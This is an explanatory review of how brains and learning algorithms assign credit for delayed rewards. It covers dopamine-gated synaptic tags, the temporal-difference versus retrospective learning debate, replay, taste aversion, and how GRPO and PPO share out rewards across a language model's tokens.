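The spines grew most when dopamine release began 0.6 seconds after the pairings started. They still grew when it began one second after the pairings ended, but not when it began four seconds after they ended or one second before they started. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) also describes a window of only a few seconds. An enzyme called CaMKII may be part of the tag, since its activity stayed within the stimulated spine and lasted about as long as the window.

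Experiments elsewhere in the brain found different windows and different chemicals:

| Region | Which neuron fires first | Chemical and effect | Longest delay that worked | Delay that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Sender | Dopamine strengthens | 1 s | 4 s |
| Cortex | Sender | Noradrenaline strengthens | 5 s | 10 s |
| Cortex | Receiver | Serotonin weakens | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Hippocampus | Receiver | Dopamine strengthens | 1 min | 10 min |

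In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, a synapse normally weakens if the receiving neuron fires before the sending one, but it strengthens if dopamine follows soon enough. *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity* (Foncelle, Mendes and colleagues, 2018) reports that the synapse did not change when dopamine was given 10 minutes later, and weakened as usual when it was given 30 minutes later. These experiments used slices of brain tissue, so the timing may differ in a behaving animal.

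The separate tags for strengthening and weakening in the cortex could also determine when a synapse stops changing. In experiments on visual cortex, learning stopped at the right point even though the researchers delivered the chemical signal themselves. The standard account, in which learning stops because an expected reward produces no prediction error, does not explain this, since the animal's expectations could not have cancelled the signal. Huertas, Schwettmann and Shouval (2016), in *The Role of Multiple Neuromodulators in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as a competition between the two tags. In their model, the weakening tag starts larger but fades with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the strengthening tag. If the weakening tag starts 1.5 times as large, the two are equal about 0.9 seconds after the network falls silent. If the reward comes later than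 that, the strengthening tag is larger when it arrives, so the connections grow and the activity lasts longer on the next trial. Once activity continues until about 0.9 seconds before the reward, the tags cancel out and learning stops.

### Learning a place in one lap

The hippocampus has another form of learning, called *behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, that spans seconds and doesn't need repeated pairings. Many neurons in the hippocampus are *place cells*, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In experiments on mice running along a treadmill, researchers triggered a *plateau potential*, a long electrical event in the branches of one such neuron. Inputs that were active seconds before or after the event changed in strength, and the neuron began to fire around the place where the event had happened.

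Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, modelled it with two factors instead of three. Activity in the sending neuron alone sets the tags, and the plateau potential provides the signal that turns them into change. In their simulations, a clear place field (the stretch of track where the neuron fires) appears after one lap. Further laps bring each input towards a strength of

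$$W = \frac{I_p}{I_p + I_d}$$

where $I_p$ and $I_d$ measure how much the strengthening and weakening tags overlap with the signal. An input with overlaps of 3 and 1 settles at 0.75 of the maximum. Far from the plateau potential, the weakening tag dominates, so an older place field elsewhere on the track gradually disappears.

The window is measured in time, so the distance it covers depends on how fast the mouse runs. An input active two seconds before the event represents a place 23 centimetres back if the mouse runs at 11.6 centimetres per second, the speed in the model, and 46 centimetres back if it runs twice as fast. Faster runners therefore have wider place fields in the model. The rule also strengthens inputs that become active after the event, so it can't test what caused the event. It is better suited to recording which places lie near an important one.

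### Narrowing down the movement

A mouse can turn, rear and sniff within a second or two, so a tag that lasts for seconds marks several movements. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2024) studied how mice find the movement that led to the reward. The researchers tracked the animals' spontaneous movements and activated dopamine neurons whenever a mouse made the movement they had chosen.

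After the first stimulations, the mice made the chosen movement more often, along with similar movements and others they had made in the preceding few seconds. With repetition, the extra movements became less frequent and the mice increasingly made the one that triggered dopamine. We would expect this from a learner that credits everything it did recently and relies on repetition to correct its mistakes, because only the chosen movement precedes every burst of dopamine.

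The researchers also made dopamine stimulation depend on two movements in sequence. When a mouse's spontaneous behaviour usually left a long gap between the two, the mouse refined the second movement before the first. Credit thus spread backwards in stages, somewhat as value does in one-step temporal-difference learning. Because the stimulation directly triggered dopamine release, these experiments show how animals use a dopamine signal, but not how the brain normally computes one.

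### Does dopamine signal a prediction error?

The temporal-difference account holds that dopamine tells the brain how much to raise or lower its predictions. In 2022, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed instead that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times a day and food arrives 10 times, always after a bell. Looking forward, the bell leads to food 10 per cent of the time. Looking back, a bell preceded the food every time. An animal that stores the backward link can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

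$$P(\text{food} \mid \text{bell}) = P(\text{bell} \mid \text{food}) \times \frac{P(\text{food})}{P(\text{bell})} = 1 \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.1$$

The advantage is that rewards are much rarer than cues, so the animal needs to search its memory only when something important happens. In this model, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. The model also reproduces blocking and the classic responses to cues and rewards, so the older findings can't decide between the two accounts. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests on mice for which the accounts made different predictions. Five of them were:

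| Test | Temporal-difference prediction | Retrospective prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mice receive their first sugar water, at random times about 12 s apart | Dopamine response to sugar shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows |
| The wait since the last sugar is unusually long | Smaller response | Larger response |
| The delay between cue and sugar increases from 3 to 9 s | Response to the cue shrinks | Little change |
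| Sugar stops following the cue | Response to the cue disappears as the mice stop licking | Response persists |
| Two cues precede the sugar, and researchers suppress dopamine from the second cue onwards | Mice don't learn about the first cue | Mice learn about it, but more slowly |

The results matched the retrospective prediction in every case. The growing response to unexpected sugar is especially hard to explain with the standard account, because a prediction error can't exceed the error for a completely unpredicted reward. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response didn't grow because they were slowly discovering that sugar was good. But Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every temporal-difference model. These models' predictions depend on which states the animal distinguishes, and theorists can assume almost anything about those.

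#### Where does the brain get its clock?

Cone and colleagues raise another objection to this freedom. The outside world may not change in the seconds between a cue and a reward, so a temporal-difference learner needs an internal clock to supply the intermediate states. Any cue might matter, so every cue would need its own clock before learning began. If each clock covered ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, 10,000 possible cues would require a million states. A single general-purpose network doesn't solve the problem, because its activity after a cue depends on which cues came before it.

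In their alternative, FLEX, the clock develops during learning and only for cues that lead to reward. Some neurons learn to stay active until the reward is due, and others learn to fire at that moment and suppress the dopamine response. The suppression can't develop until the timing is right, so the response to the cue grows before the response to the reward shrinks. In the juice example, dopamine might briefly be 8 at the cue and 9 at the juice, a total of 17. Under temporal-difference learning, the total never exceeds the original 10. Cone and colleagues reanalysed data from several earlier experiments and found this temporary rise in the total. After learning, the dopamine response in FLEX closely resembles a prediction error, including the dip when a reward fails to arrive. This may be why experiments that record only trained animals support the standard account.

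#### The defence of temporal-difference learning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment whose results went against the retrospective model. Mice smelled odour A in 40 per cent of trials, and water followed it in three-quarters of those trials. Another 40 per cent of trials had neither odour nor water. The researchers then added water to three-quarters of these empty trials. One group of mice received this water without warning, and another received it after a new odour, C.

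In both groups, odour A now preceded half of all rewards instead of all of them, so a simple backward measure predicts the same loss of interest in A. Yet only the mice that got water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell much further than the other group's. Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the response to A is the *rise* in predicted value when the odour arrives. If water may come at any moment, the value before the odour is already higher and the rise is smaller. When odour C comes before the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing can tell that water isn't imminent, so the value before odour A stays lower.

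The explanation works only under certain assumptions about the wait between trials. A model with no states for the wait predicted no change in either group, and a model with a perfect clock predicted a fall in both. In the successful model, the mouse becomes increasingly confident that the next trial is near. Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks on prediction errors without specifying any states, and the networks developed similar representations. This partly answers the criticism that theorists choose states to fit the data. But the networks learned by backpropagation, and Cone and colleagues regard the usual way of training such networks as biologically implausible.

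*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* reached the opposite conclusion in rats. Each of two cues was followed by a different food, and one of those foods also came without a cue. A causal model fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

#### Learning speed and erased memories

In 2026, the laboratory behind the retrospective model published two further challenges. In one, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sugar water, either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The mice rewarded every minute needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone, and those rewarded every ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. Dopamine responses to the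 tone emerged after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards.

The retrospective model produces this rule because it learns at each reward, by an amount that depends on how rare rewards are. Temporal-difference learning can match it by using a higher learning rate when rewards are rarer, but the standard theory doesn't require it to.

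In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied how mice forget. The mice first learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. When the sugar returned, they relearned within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. Another group had the same training with rewarded tone B trials mixed in. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it. On the retrospective account, each reward that came without tone A weakened the backward link from sugar to A.

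The strongest evidence comes from a third group of mice, which first stopped responding to tone A in sessions without sugar and then, in later sessions, heard only tone B with its usual rewards. These mice also relearned tone A slowly. Some prediction-error models explain surviving memories by assuming that animals store "sugar" and "no sugar" periods separately, but those models predict quick relearning here. When the researchers used the mixed procedure and suppressed dopamine at the rewards after tone B, the memory of tone A survived. Dopamine at a reward therefore affected the mice's memory of a cue that had not preceded that reward.

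Jeong and colleagues also answered Qian's experiment by arguing that mice come to treat cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, so odour C preserved the link between water and odour A. They found signs of this in both sets of data and may be right, but their explanation adds an assumption of the kind they had criticized in temporal-difference models.

The simplest version of the standard account, with fixed states and a constant learning rate, now looks hard to defend. More flexible versions remain possible, but none has yet explained both the odour experiment and the erased memories. The three-factor rule is compatible with either account because it requires only a chemical signal that arrives while the tags last. That signal could carry either the size of an error or an instruction to look for causes.

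### Telling individual neurons their share

A tag shows that a synapse was recently active, but not whether its activity helped. Working out which synapses helped is the structural credit problem, and it is harder in the brain because a synapse can use only the signals that physically reach it. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, explain that a rule can improve performance without finding the best possible change. Small changes are enough as long as together they point at least partly in the right direction, though even that is hard to achieve with local information.

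Brain cells might use REINFORCE's method, which correlates each unit's random variations with a shared reward signal. This method needs only a broadcast signal like dopamine, but it is slow. If 10,000 neurons contribute equally and independently to the return, each accounts for a ten-thousandth of the return's variance, so a neuron would need about 10,000 attempts before the effect of its own activity was as large as the sampling error.

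Backpropagation avoids this by calculating a separate signal for every unit. In the three-factor rule, this means replacing the shared signal $M$ with one for each neuron, $M_i$. Calculating it exactly would require feedback connections that match the forward ones, and a brain has no obvious way to keep the two matched. Gerstner and colleagues describe models that avoid this requirement by using fixed, random feedback:

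$$M_i = \sum_k b_{ik}\,(\hat y_k - y_k)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the target and actual activity of output neuron $k$, and $b_{ik}$ is a random feedback weight. These networks can still learn because the forward connections adapt to the feedback. In one model, the feedback arrives at the *apical dendrites*, long branches that extend from many cortical neurons towards the surface of the brain. Ordinary inputs arrive nearer the cell body, so the neuron can keep its teaching signal partly separate from its activity.

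Francioni, Tang and colleagues in Mark Harnett's laboratory tested this idea in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, first released in 2023. In most experiments, nobody knows what a given neuron ought to do, so the researchers assigned the roles themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected their activity to a pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. A correct teaching signal would therefore have opposite signs for the two groups, even though their neurons were intermingled in the same tissue.

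The researchers recorded the cell bodies and apical dendrites of the same neurons. The difference in activity between the two reflected reward and error, and its sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to. It also predicted whether the neuron would become more or less active as the mouse learned. Using light to disrupt these dendritic signals impaired learning. A uniform broadcast could not have produced opposite signs in neighbouring neurons, so the cortex appears to have teaching signals specific to individual neurons. The experiment doesn't show that the brain computes these signals by anything like backpropagation. The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, whereas most neurons affect behaviour only through many others, and structural credit is hardest to assign when the effect is indirect.

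## How does the brain find the right cause when time and other events intervene?

The synaptic tags that link a reward to recent activity mostly fade within seconds, yet a rat can learn to avoid a food that made it ill hours later. A tag that decays with a time constant of 10 seconds would shrink by a factor of about 10⁷⁸ in 30 minutes. If tags faded slowly enough to last that long, the rat's walk home would also get blamed for the illness, much as the baby's failed reaches for the bottle got credit.

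Traces can also fail over short gaps if something else happens in between. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, points out that a reward signal can reinforce irrelevant cues because they came shortly before the reward. Suppose a person makes one choice, makes an unrelated one 16 seconds later, and sees the result of the first choice 6 seconds after that. With a fading time of 10 seconds, the first choice has 11 per cent of its trace left when the result appears and the second has 55 per cent, so the wrong choice gets five times as much credit.

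Experiments suggest four ways the brain can solve these problems. It can hold the cause in memory until the result arrives, infer the cause afterwards, replay the events that led to the result, or start with assumptions about which causes produce which results.

### Crediting one choice among several

The simplest alternative to a chemical tag is for neurons to keep firing. In *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex*, Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) trained three rats to choose between two arms of a maze, one of which gave water more often. The rats learned the outcome only after returning to a central corridor, where nothing around them showed which arm they had visited. During the last second or so before the outcome, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex still differed according to the rat's choice. Only 4 to 8 per cent of neurons, depending on the area,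 showed the difference throughout that time, so different neurons held the record at different moments. These recordings are correlational, and a chemical tag can last at least as long.

Linking a reward to one choice among several seems to depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, gave six macaques a choice of three pictures on every trial. Each picture had its own probability of reward, which drifted during the session, and about halfway through, a different picture became the most likely to bring a reward. The researchers then removed part of the orbitofrontal cortex from three of the monkeys.

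These monkeys could still find the best picture at the start of a session, but they did badly after the best picture changed. They switched between pictures more often than they had before surgery, which doesn't fit one common explanation for such failures, that the animals couldn't give up an old choice.

The monkeys with lesions were crediting rewards to the wrong choices. Suppose a monkey picks A several times, then tries B and gets a reward. A healthy monkey becomes more likely to choose B again, but the monkeys with lesions became more likely to return to A, especially after a long run of A choices. They were also more likely to repeat B if A had earned a reward just before it. Neither effect extended to C, the picture they hadn't recently chosen.

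A learner that relied on a fading trace would make the first of these mistakes. Suppose a choice keeps 70 per cent of its credit with each trial that passes. If a reward for B follows four choices of A, B gets a credit of 1, while the four A choices get 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24, or about 1.8 in total. A fading trace also explains why the monkeys began each session well. As long as a monkey keeps choosing A, crediting all its recent choices works as well as crediting the right one.

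Walton and colleagues confirmed this with rewards whose probabilities never changed. The monkeys with lesions learned as quickly as the others on two schedules, but more slowly on the one with the fewest rewards, where they switched between pictures more often. Healthy monkeys also spread some credit to neighbouring choices, so this cruder learning is probably always present but usually outweighed. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* reports that human brains also seem to run causal and time-based learning in parallel.

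The lesions are causal evidence, but later work suggests that the critical area is elsewhere. Walton's team removed tissue by suction, which also cuts nerve fibres passing through it. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* cites a finding that macaques have trouble with such reversals after suction but not after toxins that kill neurons and spare the fibres. According to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, the critical area is 47/12o, which lies further to the side.

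In *Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity*, Folloni, Fouragnan and colleagues (2021) tested that area directly in four macaques. They temporarily disrupted its activity by aiming ultrasound at it for 40 seconds. The monkeys became less likely to repeat a choice that had earned a reward, and their decisions depended more on how plentiful rewards had been in general. Ultrasound aimed at another prefrontal area had no such effect.

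### Keeping a choice pending

In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people make another choice before seeing the result of an earlier one. Twenty people repeatedly chose between two abstract shapes while in a brain scanner. Each shape could lead to either of two gift cards, with probabilities that drifted over time. The number of points on each card changed from trial to trial, so people needed to keep track of which shape was likely to lead to which card.

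In half of the blocks, the result appeared 4 to 8 seconds after the choice. In the others, it appeared after the person had made the next choice, about 22 seconds after the choice that caused it. People mostly credited the right shape in both conditions, though somewhat less precisely when another choice intervened.

The researchers trained a classifier to use brain activity at the moment a result appeared to identify the shape that caused it. The classifier succeeded in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus when no other choice intervened, but found no significant signal for that shape anywhere in the brain when one did. But the right lateral frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the newer choice, whose result was still pending. On trials where this information was clearer, the same choice was also clearer in the orbitofrontal cortex and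 hippocampus when its result appeared about 15 seconds later.

Another classifier learned to recognize each shape from brain activity recorded while people simply viewed it. It detected the responsible shape in left hippocampal activity when the result appeared, even if people had made another choice in between. People whose orbitofrontal activity showed the shape more clearly also assigned credit more precisely.

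These results suggest that the frontopolar cortex stores the pending choice, and that the other two areas represent it again when the result arrives, so that the brain can link the choice to its result. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not interfere with the frontopolar cortex. They also told people which choice each result belonged to, so the study tested how people apply a known rule, not how they discover one.

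Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, found a similar correlation in 28 people who invested money with four partners and four slot machines. People whose prefrontal activity distinguished the options more clearly scored higher on the precision of their credit assignment. A score of 1 means that a result affects only the partner or machine that produced it. The average was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines.

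### Working out the cause afterwards

A person who remembers a choice may still need to learn what its result depended on before they can credit the right cause. *Model-Based Inference of the Past Guides Model-Free Credit Assignment* gives the example of a colleague who helps only when she is in a bad mood. She agrees to help you, and you later hear that her son had a car accident that morning. You can then infer that she agreed because you asked while she was in a bad mood.

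Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, studied this kind of inference with a treasure hunt. Forty people first learned which two rooms each of four objects opened. A key opened the green and brown rooms, for example, and a stove opened the green and blue ones. Any room might contain treasure. On every third trial, people chose a pair of objects, and an invisible "ghost" secretly used one of the two at random. One such trial might go like this:

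| What the person sees | Chance that the ghost used the key |
|---|---|
| They choose the key and the stove as a pair | 50% |
| The green room opens and contains treasure | 50%, because both objects open it |
| The brown room opens and is empty | 100%, because the stove can't open it |

An eligibility trace would credit the key and the stove equally for the treasure, because the person chose both at the same moment. Someone who remembers which objects open which rooms can credit the key alone.

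To find out which they did, the researchers sometimes had people choose between the key and the stove on the next trial. Both objects open the green room, so treasure there is no reason to prefer either one. Yet people were more likely to choose the key if the green room had contained treasure. They had apparently given the key extra credit for a reward they saw before they could tell which object had produced it.

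That effect was only just statistically significant. Other comparisons measured credit for the second room, which revealed the ghost's choice. Treasure there made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose the object the ghost had used, and about 9 points more likely to choose the one it had rejected. The rejected object should have gained nothing, so people seem to have made or used the inference only some of the time. Models based on eligibility traces couldn't reproduce the difference between the two objects. People had no practical reason to identify the ghost's choice, because they could plan equally well by remembering which rooms had contained treasure.

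In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (2021), Deserno, Moran and colleagues repeated the task with 62 people. Each person took levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, on one day and a placebo on another. When assigning credit for the second room, people favoured the ghost's object on levodopa but not on placebo. This is causal evidence that dopamine strengthens the influence of inference on credit. The placebo results also cast some doubt on the size of the original effect, which was absent on this measure and borderline in a model fitted to all the choices.

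### Replaying what led to the reward

Moran and colleagues suggest two ways the key could get credit for treasure that appeared before the ghost's choice was clear. The brain could wait until the end of the trial before learning anything, or it could credit both objects at first and later replay the trial with the key as the object used.

The best-known evidence of replay comes from the rat hippocampus. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported in 2006 that when a rat paused at the end, the cells often fired again in reverse order and much faster than during the run.

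Replay could credit a whole series of steps, whereas the experiments on pending choices and on inference each concerned a single choice. Suppose a rat takes 10 seconds to reach some food and then replays the route backwards in 0.2 seconds. The cells for the start of the route, which fired 10 seconds before the reward, fire again about 0.2 seconds after it, close enough in time for short-lived synaptic tags to link the two. Replaying the steps in reverse order could also speed up learning, as it does in prioritized sweeping.

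In 2016, Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster found that rats replayed a route backwards more often when the reward at its end grew and less often when it shrank. The rate of forward replay didn't change in this way. Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded magnetic signals from people's brains during a game in which several starting points led to the same destinations. After a reward, people replayed backwards routes other than the one they had just taken, and this replay was associated with better learning about those routes.

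These findings are correlational. In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues tested causation by using electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs. The rats then had difficulty learning to alternate between two arms of a maze, a task that required them to remember their previous visit. But the pulses interrupted both forward and backward replay, so the experiment doesn't show that backward replay assigns credit.

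*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* also reports signs of retrospective updating in people's ratings of how much they valued different shapes. The ratings suggested that people had used a model after each outcome to work out what they should have chosen, which their choices alone didn't reveal. The researchers consider this consistent with some accounts of replay, but ratings can't show whether replay took place.

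### Linking a meal to an illness

Many animals, including people, develop an aversion to an unfamiliar food if they fall ill after eating it. One experience can be enough, even if the illness begins several hours later. Gallo and Rolls (2012), in *Chemosensory learning and memory*, note that when John Garcia and colleagues discovered this ability, it challenged the learning theory of the time.

A long-lasting molecular tag could explain part of it. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found that a new taste leaves two traces in rats. A strong one lasts about three hours, and a weaker one, which can't form without it, lasts up to eight. The strong trace depends on a chemical pathway in the insular cortex, which processes taste. This pathway includes CaMKII, the enzyme that may also be part of the much briefer tag in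 the striatum. The pathway does not maintain the weaker trace, so something else must explain the last few hours.

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, looked for where the brain links a taste to later illness. They gave mice a sweet grape drink and made them ill 30 minutes later. Mice that had never had the drink avoided it afterwards, while mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

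The researchers then recorded neurons in the central amygdala. About a third of them responded to the new flavour. Almost all became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so continuous firing couldn't have linked the flavour to the later illness. When the illness signal arrived half an hour later, it reactivated mainly the neurons that had responded to the flavour and had little effect on those that had responded to water. The neurons that the signal activated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mice drank it again days later.

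Part of this evidence is causal. Stimulating the neurons that signal illness was enough to create an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one. Destroying these neurons impaired learning and eliminated the selective reactivation. But nobody blocked the reactivation alone, so the evidence that it strengthens the memory is still correlational.

The brain still needs a tag even with reactivation. The illness signal reaches the amygdala long after the flavour neurons have quietened, so something must distinguish them from their neighbours. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest the enzyme PKA, whose activity rose for tens of seconds when mice drank something new and hardly changed when they drank something familiar. They think its later effects could keep the neurons responsive for much longer. Such a tag would mark the right neurons, and reactivation would make them fire together with the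 illness signal. The insular tag could play a similar role for taste, though how the two areas work together is unclear.

Another candidate is the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, found that acetylcholine reaches the central amygdala both while a mouse drinks something new and when the mouse later feels ill. It makes neurons there more responsive, and experiments that manipulated its release showed that it helps mice learn to avoid the flavour.

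It is also unclear how precisely the brain can identify the food that caused the illness. Zimmerman's recordings compared a new flavour with water, but a real meal may contain several new flavours. If one tag marked them all, the blame would be spread among them.

### Why taste gets the blame for nausea

A meal is also accompanied by sights and sounds, yet rats readily blame the taste. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash and a click whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks, and later tested the flavour separately from the light and sound:

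| What followed drinking | Flavour alone | Light and sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Little effect |
| Shock | Little effect | Rats avoided drinking |

The results suggest that rats have different expectations about the causes of illness and pain. Both groups would have avoided the flavour if flavours were simply easier to notice, or everything if rats blamed whatever came before the harm. These expectations make sense in nature, where food can be poisonous but a click can't, and a sound may warn of an attack.

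Such assumptions matter most when there is little evidence. Suppose a rat starts with odds of 99 to 1 that nausea comes from something it ate rather than something it heard. If it gets sick once after both a taste and a sound, the illness fits either explanation equally well, so the odds remain 99 to 1 and the rat attributes the illness almost entirely to the taste. Without the initial assumption, the rat would have to experience the taste and the sound separately to tell which was responsible.

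Gemberling and Domjan found in 1982 that even one-day-old rats learned to associate taste with illness and texture with shock, which suggests that the assumption doesn't come from earlier meals. Experience can still influence which cause an animal blames. The mice that already knew the grape drink had drunk it four times without harm, so it was a less likely cause of their illness.

The same assumption leads to mistakes when the illness has another cause. In 1978, Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual flavour of ice cream before chemotherapy that caused nausea. These children were later more likely to refuse the ice cream than children who had eaten it without such treatment, even though the drugs had caused their nausea.

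### Liking as an early estimate

A food's taste is available immediately, but the body may take hours to detect whether the food was nourishing. In *"Liking" as an Early and Editable Draft of Long-Run Affective Value*, Peter Dayan (2022) proposes that liking is a preliminary estimate of a food's long-run worth, which the brain can later cancel. He compares it to potential-based shaping, in which early bonuses cancel out later.

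Suppose a sweet taste is worth +4 at first. When the drink's real effect becomes known, the brain adds that effect and subtracts the estimate:

| Real effect of the drink | Reward at first taste | Reward when the effect is known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishment worth 4 | +4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 |
| Illness worth −20 | +4 | −20 − 4 = −24 | −20 |

If the estimate is correct, the animal can credit its decision to drink within a second and has nothing left to learn hours later. It has to learn across the long delay only if the estimate was wrong. Taste aversion would then be a correction to a badly wrong estimate. Recordings cited by Zimmerman and colleagues fit this idea. After an animal learns to avoid a taste, its insular cortex responds to that taste more as it does to tastes that animals dislike from birth.

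Dayan's proposal is a theory about what liking is for, not an experimental finding, and artificial sweeteners are hard for it to explain. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, so if the brain subtracted the whole estimate every time, the total would be 4 − 4 = 0 and animals should eventually lose interest. Yet Sheffield and Roby found in 1950 that saccharin kept rewarding hungry rats, which suggests that the brain doesn't always subtract the whole estimate.

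## How is one reward shared out over a language model's reasoning and actions?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning often gets a single score for a very long piece of work. Its answer to a maths problem may run to thousands of *tokens*, the words and word fragments it produces one at a time, and the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. Zhang gives about 500 tokens as typical for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. A model acting as an agent works in turns, each time writing a search query, command or message and reading what comes back. In one set of software-repair tasks that Zhang cites, an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

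In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, and the state is all the text so far. The reward is zero until the end. One can also treat a whole reasoning step or turn as a single action, which leaves fewer actions to assign credit to.

### GRPO and PPO

The simplest way to share out the score is to give all of it to every token, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as the default in most language-model training. The best-known example is *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the scores. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbePO*, write the advantage of answer $i$ as

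$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so that both the mean and the standard deviation are 0.5:

| Answer | Score | Advantage of every token in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
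| 4 | 1 | +1 |

A decisive idea and a comma in the first answer both get +1. This method is REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. A reward given only for the final answer also changes the written reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Dividing by $\sigma$ also gives disproportionate influence to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. For example, a single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.6, compared with +1 for each correct answer when half are right. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division for this reason.

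PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, gives different tokens different credit. It trains a second network, called the value network, to predict the final score from the text so far, and uses generalized advantage estimation to turn changes in that prediction into credit. The value network usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so it takes a lot of memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, which doubles the total memory use.

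Both algorithms limit how far one update can move the model. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets no further increase from the update once its probability reaches 0.6. This keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much, but it doesn't affect how the score is divided.

### Why uniform credit works at all

A made-up solution with five steps shows what GRPO ignores. Suppose the model gets the question right half the time, and that we know its chance of success after every step:

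| Step | Chance of success afterwards | True advantage | GRPO's credit, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2. Finds a good method | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3. Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| 4. Notices and corrects the slip | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 5. Gives the right answer | 1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

The true advantages add up to 0.5, the score of 1 minus the initial 0.5 chance of success. Hu and colleagues show that the sum always equals this difference when the only reward comes at the end, because each step's advantage is the change in the chance of success. GRPO gives the slip and the correction equal credit.

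Uniform credit is noisy but not biased, because the error averages out over many answers. Only a fifth of the answers that contain the slip succeed, so the slip's average credit is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Answers that reach the same point and avoid the slip succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, so the step they take instead averages at least +0.4. The gap of at least 0.7 matches the gap between the true advantages. Both figures are 0.4 higher than the true advantages, but a constant shift makes no difference on average, as with REINFORCE's baseline.

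The noise matters more when more decisions affect the result. If one choice moves the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, about 10 attempts per option reduce the sampling error to half the size of the effect. If the result depends on many small choices that each change the chance of success by 2 percentage points, it takes about 5,000 attempts per option for the same relative precision. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success and a few change it a lot, which helps to explain why GRPO does well at maths.

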